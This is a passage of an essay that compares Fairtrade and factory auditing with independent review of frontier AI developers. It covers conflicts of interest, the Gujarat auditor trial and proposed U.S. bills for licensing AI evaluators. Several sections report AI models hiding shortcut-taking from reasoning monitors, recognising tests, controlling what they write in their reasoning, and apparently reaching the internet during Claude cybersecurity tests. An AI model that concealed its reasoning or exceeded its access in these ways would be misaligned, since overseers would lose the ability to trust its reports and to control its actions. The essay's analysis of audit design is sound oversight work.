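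The run was small, and Google did not use it for any model it released. In a similar run where the penalty could no longer see the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change in the first run. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

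Similarly, when a farm manager punishes anyone who complains to the auditor, complaints fall but conditions stay the same. The model need not have been afraid, though, since training only made some kinds of text less likely.

Even at the end of Google's run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning remained worth reading. But a reviewer can't judge how far to trust that reasoning without knowing how the company trained the model, including any mistakes it made. Anthropic made the same mistake as Google. It disclosed in its August report that it had exposed its models' reasoning to the same sort of pressure, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz headed his discussion of it "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot" (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). A reviewer given only the finished model and its reasoning could not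 have discovered this.

### What 10,000 clean tests can prove

Suppose a reviewer has none of these problems. The model can't tell that it is being tested, the reviewer can recognise every failure, and the model gets through 10,000 tests without one. The failure rate could still be above zero, as with the imagined safeguard that stopped 1,000 attacks. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is:

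*(1 − p)ⁿ*

The usual practice is to find the highest failure rate, *p*, at which a clean result (no failures) would still happen at least 5 percent of the time. This is called the 95 percent upper limit, and it is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. For 10,000 tests, it is about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
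|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Whether 300 failures in a million uses is acceptable depends on how serious each failure is. That rate would be excellent for a chatbot that sometimes gives a wrong date, but terrible for an agent that sometimes deletes a hospital's records.

The limit holds only if the tests resemble real use. If 10,000 tests all involve short programming tasks, they provide very little evidence about a model that runs unsupervised for a week. Asking 1,000 questions in ten slightly different wordings each doesn't provide 10,000 independent tests. And if the model recognised 9,000 of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 1,000 count, which raises the limit to 3 in 1,000.

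A misaligned model might also fail only in rare circumstances, such as when it finds the password to a system that controls its own training. That situation may come up once in millions of uses and never in the tests. Testers can recreate it only if they think of it beforehand.

### Where AI reviewers have the advantage over farm auditors

Outside reviewers have very few AI developers to watch. FLOCERT has about 6,000 customers, many of them cooperatives with hundreds of members, while only about a dozen AI developers have published safety frameworks. An auditing organisation could keep a team at each of these developers all year for less than it would cost to visit every coffee farm in Peru once. Gyges's point about METR's staffing is fair at present, but hiring more people would fix the problem.

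Reviewers can also run new tests on old models that are still available. Cheng describes a benchmark that measures how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, a skill it could use to keep things out of that reasoning. The benchmark did not exist when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Cheng, when someone later ran it on that model, the model scored higher than every current one. Nobody knew this at release, so an audit then would have missed it.

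Logs are the greatest advantage that auditors of AI developers have over Fairtrade auditors. A computer can record everything a model reads, writes and does, so an auditor could in principle review a whole year's work. Vasquez's employer would have had to film every day of the harvest to produce a comparable record.

Anthropic's search for security incidents shows that searching transcripts can uncover incidents but can also miss them. In July the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. In August, while preparing files for METR, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million, about 2 percent, for signs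 of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The company could find out in August what a model had done in January, which a farm auditor could hardly ever do. It also found the missing transcripts because METR was about to look at them, before METR had examined anything. Preparing for an audit can evidently make an organisation check its own records. In this case the preparation exposed a problem, whereas the staged farm audits in South Africa had hidden problems.

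However, the first search failed because Anthropic looked in the wrong place, and an outside reviewer given only those 141,000 transcripts would have made the same mistake. A full set of logs is also far too large for people to read, so a machine has to choose what they see. In the wider search, Claude made that choice, a model from the same family as those under investigation. This may be unavoidable with 9.2 million transcripts, but a reviewer should at least plant some known incidents among them and count how many Claude finds.

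A developer may also not monitor all its systems in the same way. A heading in Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report refers to an instance of "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". A reviewer would have to establish that the logs cover everything before relying on them. One way would be to compare them with records that the company keeps for other reasons, such as how much computing power each project used. If those records show a thousand chips in use all weekend and the logs show nothing running, the company would have to explain what the chips were doing.

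The logs are still the company's own records, like a farmer's wage book. In the four incidents, the organisations whose systems Claude entered may also have had records, so a reviewer might have been able to compare the two sets. When a model deliberately does poor safety research or misleads a colleague inside the company, no outside organisation has records to compare with the company's.

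## Who pays the auditor and who answers for a wrong certificate

In most industries, the company that would suffer from a bad report chooses and pays the auditor. Even without a bribe, this can discourage auditors from reporting violations they find. Denile Samuel suspected that this arrangement was part of the problem on South Africa's wine farms.

### How a client can influence an auditor

A client who dislikes an auditor's answer can hire a different auditor. SOMO gives the example of a Brazilian dam that collapsed in 2019 and killed more than 270 people. Two certifiers had refused to certify it over safety concerns. The owner dismissed both certifiers and found another, which certified the dam using lower safety criteria.

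An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient, so the client may not need to dismiss anyone. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

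Competition on price can also make audits worse. A client who only wants the certificate has no reason to pay for a thorough audit, so an auditor who plans an extra day on site will either absorb the cost or charge for it and lose the job to a cheaper competitor.

The threat of punishment works in the other direction. If an auditor cared only about money, a false report would pay whenever:

*gain from the false report > chance of being caught × cost of being caught*

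To deter a false report, the punishment has to cost the auditor 50 times what the report is worth to them if the chance of being caught is 2 percent, but only five times if the chance is 20 percent.

### FLOCERT's fees and safeguards

A cooperative pays FLOCERT a one-off application fee and then an annual fee, which covers regular audits and is due even in years without an audit. If an audit costs more than planned, FLOCERT can charge €406 for each additional day. It charges separately for a follow-up audit if the results of the first one make it necessary.

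FLOCERT charges a flat fee, so it earns no more from a pass than from a fail in the year of the audit, though a cooperative that loses its certificate stops paying. FLOCERT has about 6,000 customers and can easily afford to lose one. The flat fee gives it more reason to keep audits short than to make them lenient, since extra hours on a farm usually bring in no extra money.

FLOCERT's strongest protection is probably that no other company certifies producers against Fairtrade's standards, so a cooperative that fails can't look for an easier Fairtrade certifier. The cooperative could switch to another label, such as the Rainforest Alliance's, but it would have to give up the Fairtrade Mark.

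FLOCERT also has five safeguards for its impartiality, each of which deals with a different part of the problem:

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| FLOCERT pays its auditors the same whatever they find | A cooperative paying the auditor more for a pass | FLOCERT depending on its customers' fees |
| The same auditor visits a customer at most three times in a row | An auditor and a manager becoming friends over many years | One lenient auditor covering a whole three-year cycle |
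| A second person checks the evaluation | Careless or biased scoring | Mistakes about things the auditor never saw or wrote down |
| An Impartiality Committee watches for commercial and other pressure | Managers favouring a valuable customer | A manager on the farm deceiving the auditor |
| DAkkS, the German national accreditation body, audits FLOCERT every year | Unequal treatment of customers, or decisions without a proper evaluation | A well-documented decision based on bad evidence |

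The Impartiality Committee began its second term in July 2026 with five members, including a former FLOCERT employee and people from other certification bodies. They presumably know where a certifier is likely to cut corners, but some may share the certification industry's assumptions about what a normal audit looks like.

DAkkS accredits FLOCERT under ISO 17065, the successor to the standard that FLO said it followed in 2007. DAkkS and Fairtrade International both hear complaints about how FLOCERT has handled a case. But Fairtrade International owns FLOCERT, and the Fairtrade system depends on licence fees from products that carry the mark, so it would lose income if FLOCERT withdrew many certificates.

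All five safeguards concern the auditor or the paperwork, and none requires a second person to revisit the same farm and check the first auditor's findings.

### A randomised trial of pollution auditors

Duflo and colleagues tested that idea, among others, in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high potential to pollute to hire private auditors. The auditors visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution and sent their reports to the state regulator.

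The old system had safeguards similar to some of FLOCERT's. The regulator certified audit teams and had to recertify them every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for filing false reports. Even so, the regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers before the trial that the reports were unreliable.

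The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000.
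- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of these plants, without telling the auditors beforehand.

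Under the old system, auditors were making up numbers. For particles from boiler chimneys, they reported 7 percent of plants over the legal limit, but the repeat readings put 59 percent over it. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously clustered just under the limit, where a made-up number would pass a plant without looking too good to be true. Of their readings, 73 percent were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the repeat readings.

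Across all the pollutants, 28.8 percent of the old system's audit readings falsely showed that a plant was complying. The new system cut this by 23.4 percentage points, or about 80 percent:

*28.8 − 23.4 = 5.4 percent*

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) lower at plants in the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to be statistically significant.

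The effect on emissions is less certain than the effect on auditors' honesty. It depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1 percent of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine, citing the plants' bad records. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants reduced their emissions the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them, but many remained over the limit.

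### Which part of the new system worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts as a package, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. An auditor paid a generous flat fee could still take money from the plant if nobody repeated the readings. And if plants could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work.

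The evidence about individual parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests the bonus helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat readings helped, because auditors whose clients had recently been re-checked became more accurate at plants in the old system too.

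The trial rules out some explanations for the improvement more clearly than it identifies the cause. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants assigned to them than at those that had hired them. So the improvement did not come from using more honest firms or from firms having more money to spend. Certification and the three-year limit can't have been enough to produce honest reporting either, because the old system had both.

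Fairtrade could copy the repeat visits without changing who pays. Re-checking 20 percent of FLOCERT's audits would require about 700 extra visits a year. To check pickers' wages, the second auditor would have to arrive within a few weeks, before the pickers went home.

The results might not carry over fully, because a frightened worker may give a second auditor the same false answer, whereas a second engineer can measure the same chimney again. Gujarat's regulator also had real power. In the year before the trial, it cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of these plants. Honest reports would probably have reduced pollution less if nobody had been likely to act on them.

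### Why some factory auditors report more violations

The number of violations auditors report varies with who is on the audit team as well as who pays for the audit. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supplied international companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when a team member had audited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when the team was all men.

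The study was observational, and nobody counted the violations the auditors had missed, so a team that reports more violations might be better at finding them or just fussier. Factories that pay for their own audits may also differ in other ways from those whose customers pay. But the result on payment is consistent with the Gujarat trial, and the result on repeat visits supports rotating individual auditors, as FLOCERT does.

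The study also suggests that FLOCERT's limit of three visits in a row by the same auditor may be too high, since the auditors it covered reported less at factories they had visited before. FLOCERT also normally sends only one auditor, so no colleague is there to notice what that auditor overlooks.

### The factory fire in Karachi

On 11 September 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 people. Many couldn't escape because exits were locked and windows were barred. About three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions, including health and safety.

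Social Accountability International, an American non-profit, wrote the standard for that certificate. RINA, an Italian certifier, issued the certificate, but a local subcontractor had inspected the factory. The factory's main customer was KiK, a German discount clothing chain. Because several organisations were involved, it was hard for the victims' families to establish who was responsible.

Four of the victims sued KiK in Germany. The court in Dortmund dismissed the case in January 2019 because they had sued too late under Pakistani law. KiK, the buyer, had agreed in 2016 to pay about $5 million in compensation, but that settlement did not establish the certifier's responsibility.

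In 2018, the families and several campaign groups complained about RINA to an office of the Italian government that handles disputes under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The office can mediate but can't order anyone to pay damages. The mediation produced a proposed settlement, which RINA refused to sign in 2020.

In 2020 a Pakistani court found that arsonists had started the fire, and RINA's defenders can argue that an inspector could hardly have predicted arson. The certificate was still wrong, because a fire safety check is supposed to establish whether people can get out however a fire starts, and people couldn't get out of this building.

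Courts sometimes hold certifiers responsible. In 2021, a Paris appeal court found the German certifier TÜV Rheinland negligent over breast implants that a French company had filled with industrial silicone. European law required a certificate for those implants and set out the certifier's duties. By contrast, SA8000 is a private standard, and the workers in Karachi had no contract with RINA.

A coffee cooperative signs the contract with FLOCERT and pays its fees. If FLOCERT wrongly certifies the cooperative, a picker who is owed wages can complain, but the complaints process isn't meant to pay him those wages. SOMO says auditors in general "seldom face legal consequences" for inaccurate reports, and that the reports are typically confidential, so the people affected may not know what the auditor wrote.

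### How AI reviewers are paid and chosen

The main outside reviewers of AI companies depend less on their clients' money than most factory auditors do. METR relies mainly on donations. In 2025 it said it had taken no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they had given it free model access and computing credits. Apollo Research has received grants and done paid work for developers. Taxpayers fund the British and American government institutes.

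In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said it offers to pay its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the results. The rule against tying payment to results is useful but fairly weak. The plants in Gujarat could have followed it and still got a favourable report by hiring a different auditor the following year.

Refusing the money doesn't remove this pressure, because a reviewer also needs access. Developers decide which reviewers to invite, what to show them and whether to invite them back. If one of the four companies in METR's pilot stopped cooperating, METR would lose a quarter of the companies it was able to examine this way, whereas FLOCERT loses one of its 6,000 customers when a cooperative leaves.

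Donations can also put pressure on a reviewer. A donor who is very worried about AI might prefer alarming findings, which would push the reviewer in the opposite direction from a developer's money.

Reviewers generally have to sign confidentiality agreements too. When METR published its report on GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required the right to review and approve the text. Anthropic had a similar power over METR's October 2026 review but did not use it. FLOCERT's customers can appeal a decision, but they have no right to approve the auditor's findings.

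Nobody accredits METR or Apollo Research to judge whether an AI model is dangerous. Companies that certify AI management systems under ISO 42001 can be accredited, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for them. An accreditor could check that METR manages its conflicts of interest and keeps proper records, but it would struggle to check whether METR is good at finding hidden aims in a model, because nobody has agreed on how to do that.

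### Two proposals for licensing evaluators

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill before Congress with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, would license some of these reviewers. The sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed it in September (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

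Under the bill, a developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and has revenue above $50 million would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it followed its own safety framework. The auditor would need "demonstrated competence" but no licence. Developers that have spent at least $10 billion and have revenue above $5 billion would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether their precautions were good enough.

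A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. Applicants would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for their tests and methods. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if the verifier's methods became obsolete, or if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate precautions. In the second case, the verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer had failed to carry out.

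This would give verifiers a strong reason to be cautious, since they could lose their licence for missing a danger but not for a false alarm alone. They would also have to report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time. A developer therefore couldn't keep a harsh report from the government, which is a clear improvement on the terms METR has had to accept.

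However, the developer would still choose the verifier and could pick a different one next time. This is uncomfortably close to the old system in Gujarat, where plants chose and paid auditors whom the regulator had certified and could disqualify. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, similar to Gujarat's repeat readings, but it wouldn't require this for any minimum share of assessments.

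Developers might also be able to choose a favourable verifier without anyone being dishonest. The bill counts precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risk, because only one of them expects the model to cure diseases.

Anthropic has been circulating a different draft, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours.

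Anthropic's draft bill sets no standards for evaluators and doesn't require them to be licensed. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them later. He quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

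Much the same thing happened in Gujarat, where plants bought audits for much less than a proper one cost. Those auditors were certified, so a licence alone would not necessarily prevent it. Bullock's warning also applies to some extent to the FRONTIER Act, especially to the yearly compliance audits, whose auditors need no licence.

There are reasonable objections to licensing. Without settled methods, officials might approve the wrong methods or shut out a small group with better ideas. A government could also use licences to reward friendly evaluators. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the first problem by letting applicants propose their own methods. It does less about the second, although it would require a yearly report to Congress on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry.

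After the criticism, Anthropic said the draft's wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other objections. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

State law could make up for a weak federal rule, unless federal law overrides it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new auditing duties on developers for catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft would also override state rules on third-party evaluation. If either became law and its evaluators proved too lenient, California couldn't respond by requiring stricter audits.

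### Who would be liable for a mistaken AI audit

The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury caused by "willful misconduct", and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Following the rules would not count as willful misconduct. A careless verifier could lose its licence, but victims could not make it pay damages.

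There is an argument for this, though it looks bad after Ali Enterprises. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A reviewer with $20 million in assets could pay at most 2 percent of a billion-dollar claim. Lawsuits might therefore compensate victims very little, and the threat of them might scare off the cautious organisations one would most want to do the work.

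The argument for immunity is weaker if verifiers can buy insurance. An insurer that might have to pay $1 billion would want to know how the verifier tests models, and would charge more if the testing was sloppy. Immunity would remove that pressure. A compromise would be to allow negligence claims up to a fixed limit, which would still penalize carelessness while letting careful verifiers get insurance.

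Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. Such records would also help settle who was at fault for a wrong certificate, because they would show what the verifier had been told before signing.

### Assigning AI reviewers instead of letting developers choose

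The Gujarat trial suggests a fairly simple change to both bills. Developers could pay into a fund, and a government office could choose the reviewers and pay them from it. The cost would be small for the largest companies. If a developer spends $10 billion over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year, a $20 million review would add about 0.6 percent to one year's spending.

A bonus for accuracy is harder to copy in AI audits, because there is no second reading to check "misalignment risk is low" against. But Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) that suggests the person paying for the checks could secretly change something and see whether the inspector reports it. For an AI audit, the government could have someone plant known faults in a model or its logs and pay reviewers partly according to how many they find, though planted faults may be easier to find than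 real ones.

At present, though, only a few organisations have the staff and the developers' trust to do a deep review. There are good reasons to keep the number small. Each extra reviewer with access to model weights or security plans adds a risk of leaks, and a group that has studied a company's systems for a year will notice things that a newcomer wouldn't. A sole reviewer also can't be undercut, which is FLOCERT's main advantage too.

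The argument against a small group is that its members may share blind spots, and nobody else can notice their mistakes. They may also get to know the company's staff too well. Short, Toffel and Hugill's finding about returning auditors is a reason for concern, since METR has now reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times. METR could send different people each time, but it would lose some of what the last team learned.

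Whether more reviewers would help depends on who selects them. Suppose a model is unsafe and each of five reviewers has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving it. If the government assigns one of them, the chance of a wrong approval is 10 percent. If the developer can try all five privately and publish the most favourable review, and their mistakes are independent, the chance is:

*1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent*

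If all five have to approve the model, the chance falls to 1 in 100,000. But if each reviewer also has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a safe model, requiring unanimity would block 41 percent of safe models. In practice the reviewers would use similar tests and read each other's papers, so their mistakes would not be independent and the real figures would be less extreme in every case.

Assigning auditors at random would change little with only two or three qualified organisations, but they could still re-check each other's work. For a narrow claim, such as a score on a hacking test or the time it takes to halt a training job, a second team could repeat the measurement in a few days. The government institutes in Britain and the United States could do this now if the developers let them, and neither would need the developers' money.

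## How an audit finding becomes a public claim

Whoever pays the auditor, hardly anyone outside the certifier reads the audit report. Shoppers see a logo, and people who follow AI see a sentence or two in a company's announcement. The auditor's doubts may not reach either group, even if everyone involved is honest.

The Fairtrade Mark is widely trusted. FLOCERT cites a 2025 consumer study by the polling company GlobeScan, in which 75 percent of people worldwide recognised the mark and 83 percent of those trusted it, or about 62 percent of everyone. Shoppers associated the mark with two main benefits, one of which was protecting farmers' and workers' rights and improving their working conditions. Auditors find the standard's requirements on rights and working conditions especially hard to check.

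### From a non-conformity to a lost certificate

A cooperative that fails part of an audit normally keeps its certificate and gets time to fix the problem. Fairtrade International gives producers up to nine months and traders up to three, and the certifier, FLOCERT, can extend the deadline to a year in justified cases. The cooperative can keep selling coffee as Fairtrade during that time unless FLOCERT suspends it.

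This is reasonable if the problem is a missing set of minutes, but harder to defend if it is a seasonal picker's unpaid wages.

FLOCERT's *Fairtrade Assurance Rules Guidelines* (2026) provide for fines, suspension and decertification for more serious or persistent breaches. The fines are for trading offences, such as selling outsiders' coffee as members' coffee, and are €500, €1,500 or €5,000, depending on the customer's annual fee. A cooperative that passed off 1,000 sacks this way would collect about $26,000 in premium alone, so it would worry much less about the fine than about the risk of losing its certificate.

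A suspended cooperative can't take on new Fairtrade buyers or advertise that it is certified, but it must still fulfil its existing contracts and can usually sign smaller new ones with its current buyers. Fairtrade International limits a suspension to six months and doesn't require the cooperative to tell its buyers about it. Coffee from a suspended cooperative can therefore still be sold in packets with the Fairtrade mark.

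Decertification is much stricter. The cooperative has to stop all Fairtrade sales immediately and tell its Fairtrade customers why. Even then, a licence agreement may allow a company that has lost its certificate to sell off goods that already carry the mark.

FLOCERT considers how severe a breach is, whether it has happened before, and whether it threatens "the Fairtrade system's credibility". The last criterion makes sense for fraud, but it could also mean that a breach reported in a newspaper leads to a harsher sanction than the same breach on a little-known farm.

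Some companies can sell Fairtrade goods before they have a certificate. A new trader may get a nine-month "Permission to Trade" once it has paid its fee, because the first auditor needs some sales to examine. New cooperatives must first go through an audit and correct any major non-conformities, but they can start selling while they fix lesser ones. FLOCERT warns that this permission "by no means represents a valid Fairtrade Certificate", but shoppers have no way of knowing that a seller has only the permission.

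Every certificate FLOCERT issues must state that the organisation and its products conform to the relevant standards. A cooperative that scored 3 on every criterion gets the same statement as one that scored 5.

### What the public can find out

In 2024, FLOCERT's auditors found 19,725 non-conformities in 3,353 audits of producers and traders, according to FLOCERT's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Only 22 percent of the audits found none. In the other 78 percent, the average was about 7.5:

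*19,725 ÷ (3,353 × 0.78) ≈ 7.5*

FLOCERT deserves credit for publishing these figures, but they don't distinguish a missing signature from an unlawful wage or show how many certificates it suspended or withdrew.

FLOCERT's *Annual Complaints Statistics 2025* (2026) reports that FLOCERT received 191 allegations against certified organisations and applicants in 2025, half of them from workers or members. It closed 88 investigations, finding 46 allegations substantiated and 22 partly substantiated, so about 77 percent of the allegations it finished investigating were at least partly right. The statistics give no total for the sanctions that followed.

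The other numbers in the same document don't show how many organisations lost their certificates. The number of certified organisations fell from 5,922 to 5,579 during 2025, but some may have left by choice, and new certifications offset some of the departures. FLOCERT also received 19 appeals, the means of challenging a suspension or decertification, but this count leaves out organisations that didn't appeal. It accepted four of the appeals and confirmed its original decision in three. FLO was more open about 2005. Its figures for that year implied that at most 13 of the 261 producers and traders in breach had lost their certificates.

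Anyone can look up an organisation's current status in Fairtrade International's online directory, *Fairtrade Finder*. A patient reader could count the organisations listed as suspended on a given day. Counting cancellations is harder, because the status "Not Certified" covers organisations whose certificates have been cancelled, those still waiting for a decision and those that never needed a certificate. Organisations whose certificates are cancelled also drop out of the directory within a year.

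Fairtrade hasn't always been willing to name a suspended producer. In September 2024 it announced that it had suspended one in South Africa over serious allegations about workers' living conditions. GroundUp's *Women on Farms is calling for better policing of the Fairtrade standards* (2024) reports that FLOCERT had suspended the same producer before, in a suspension that ended in July 2023. Fairtrade told GroundUp about both suspensions but didn't name the producer, so wine drinkers who read the article couldn't tell which bottles to avoid.

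There may have been good reasons to withhold the name, since workers could lose their jobs in a boycott. The Women on Farms Project also withheld the names of farms in its survey, in which 31 percent of the women earned less than the minimum wage. Fairtrade said it had acted "even though" it didn't have the names. The public had two reports of serious violations but couldn't connect either to a product.

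FLOCERT's audit reports are not public. Fairtrade International requires everyone involved in certification to keep what they learn confidential unless the law requires disclosure. The public is entitled to the organisation's name, contact details, certification scope and current status. The full report must include how long the audit took, how the auditor chose the sample and who translated. An outsider would need these details to judge how far to trust the certificate.

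Under FLOCERT's *CA AppealReview SOP* (2026), a cooperative needs FLOCERT's written consent to publish the letter with its appeal decision, even if it won the appeal.

Confidentiality protects commercially sensitive prices and workers who have spoken to an auditor, but a certifier could remove those details and publish the rest. Ecocert, a French certifier, runs a rival scheme called Fair for Life. According to Ecocert's *Fair for Life Certificate of Compliance* (2023), the scheme's website publishes each operation's performance as well as its status. In organic farming, the US Department of Agriculture publishes assessments of certifiers, listing each failing and whether the certifier has corrected it. One listed failing concerned a rule that certifiers must have enough trained staff.

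### What advertising regulators have decided

Law and self-regulation can stop a company from claiming more than a label supports. Two cases show how far this goes.

The first dispute was about soap and lotion. TransFair USA, which licensed fair trade seals in the United States, allowed them on personal-care products with only a small share of certified ingredients. Dr. Bronner's, a soap company certified under a different scheme, complained to the National Advertising Division about how Avon used the seals on its "mark." range. The advertising industry had set up the division to judge such disputes.

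The National Advertising Division's *NAD Recommends Transfair Modify Language Accompanying Certain Fair-Trade Seals* (2011) explains that products with these seals needed only 2 to 5 percent certified ingredients, so a 200-gram bottle of lotion could qualify with 4 to 10 grams. The NAD found the seals on Avon's packaging acceptable because a clear list of the certified ingredients appeared next to them. It recommended changing TransFair's standard wording for advertisements, which described how fair trade helped farmers but didn't disclose how little of the product was fair trade.

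TransFair agreed to change the wording. The division also recommended that Avon stop using photographs of fair trade farmworkers and a heading that invited customers to "help change the world". Avon said it disagreed but would take the recommendations into account. The words and pictures around a seal could therefore make it misleading in a magazine even if the same seal was accurate on the bottle.

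In 2017 the British supermarket Sainsbury's replaced Fairtrade on some of its tea with its own scheme, called "Fairly Traded". Stella Creasy, a member of parliament, complained to the advertising regulator, the ASA, that the name wrongly suggested a link to Fairtrade and misled shoppers about the ethical standards behind the tea.

The ASA agreed with her first complaint. Sainsbury's had argued that shoppers could click on the "Fairly Traded" logo for a full explanation. The ASA replied that the logo didn't look like a link, and that people buying groceries online decide quickly without studying the page. It told Sainsbury's not to run the advertisement again in the same form.

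The ASA rejected the second complaint because shoppers would expect a "fairly traded" scheme to have measures on prices and working conditions, and Sainsbury's had shown that it had a system for both. The ASA didn't need to establish whether tea pickers in Kenya or Malawi were better paid, and it had no practical way to do so.

Advertising regulators are seriously limited because they can compare a label with the scheme behind it, but will usually miss whatever the scheme's auditors missed. If someone had complained about Fairtrade coffee in 2006, FLO could have produced its standards and inspection procedures while Vasquez was still earning 10 soles a day.

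The Skeptic's *Socialwashing*, by the labour rights specialist Thomas van Haaren, reports that Sainsbury's label had disappeared by 2022 and that the company announced a return to Fairtrade in 2025.

### The EU's new conditions for labels

The EU now regulates certification schemes as well as advertisements. Directive 2024/825, which has applied since 27 September 2026, bans sustainability labels unless a public authority has set them up or they are based on a certification scheme, so a shop can no longer print its own uncertified green leaf label on its packets.

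Chronicle.lu's *Fairtrade Welcomes New EU Rules Against Misleading Sustainability Claims* (2026) lists five conditions for these schemes:

- The requirements are open to the public.
- Companies can apply for certification on transparent terms.
- The scheme's owner involves stakeholders in writing the standard.
- There are procedures for dealing with breaches.
- An independent third party monitors compliance.

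Fairtrade's Luxembourg branch says Fairtrade already meets all five. It probably has a good case on the first four. The fifth is less clear, because the directive requires the monitor to be independent of both the scheme's owner and the companies it checks, and Fairtrade International owns FLOCERT. Fairtrade can point to FLOCERT's ISO accreditation, since the directive lets a monitor establish its independence through recognised standards, but a critic could reply that accreditation doesn't change FLOCERT's ownership.

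None of the five conditions requires a scheme to publish what its auditors found. The directive should get rid of unsupported labels, but a shopper will still see the same logo whether the last audit found no breaches or 20.

The directive also requires a company that advertises its future environmental performance to have clear public commitments, a detailed plan and regular independent monitoring. AI developers make many promises about future safety, but the main laws on frontier AI don't require anything as demanding.

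### What the law requires of AI developers

An AI developer has no certification logo to lose, but it can drop the qualifications from an audit finding just as easily. For example, it could summarize METR's October review as "independent experts agree that the risk is low". That would be true but would leave out the reviewers' criticism of Anthropic's evidence.

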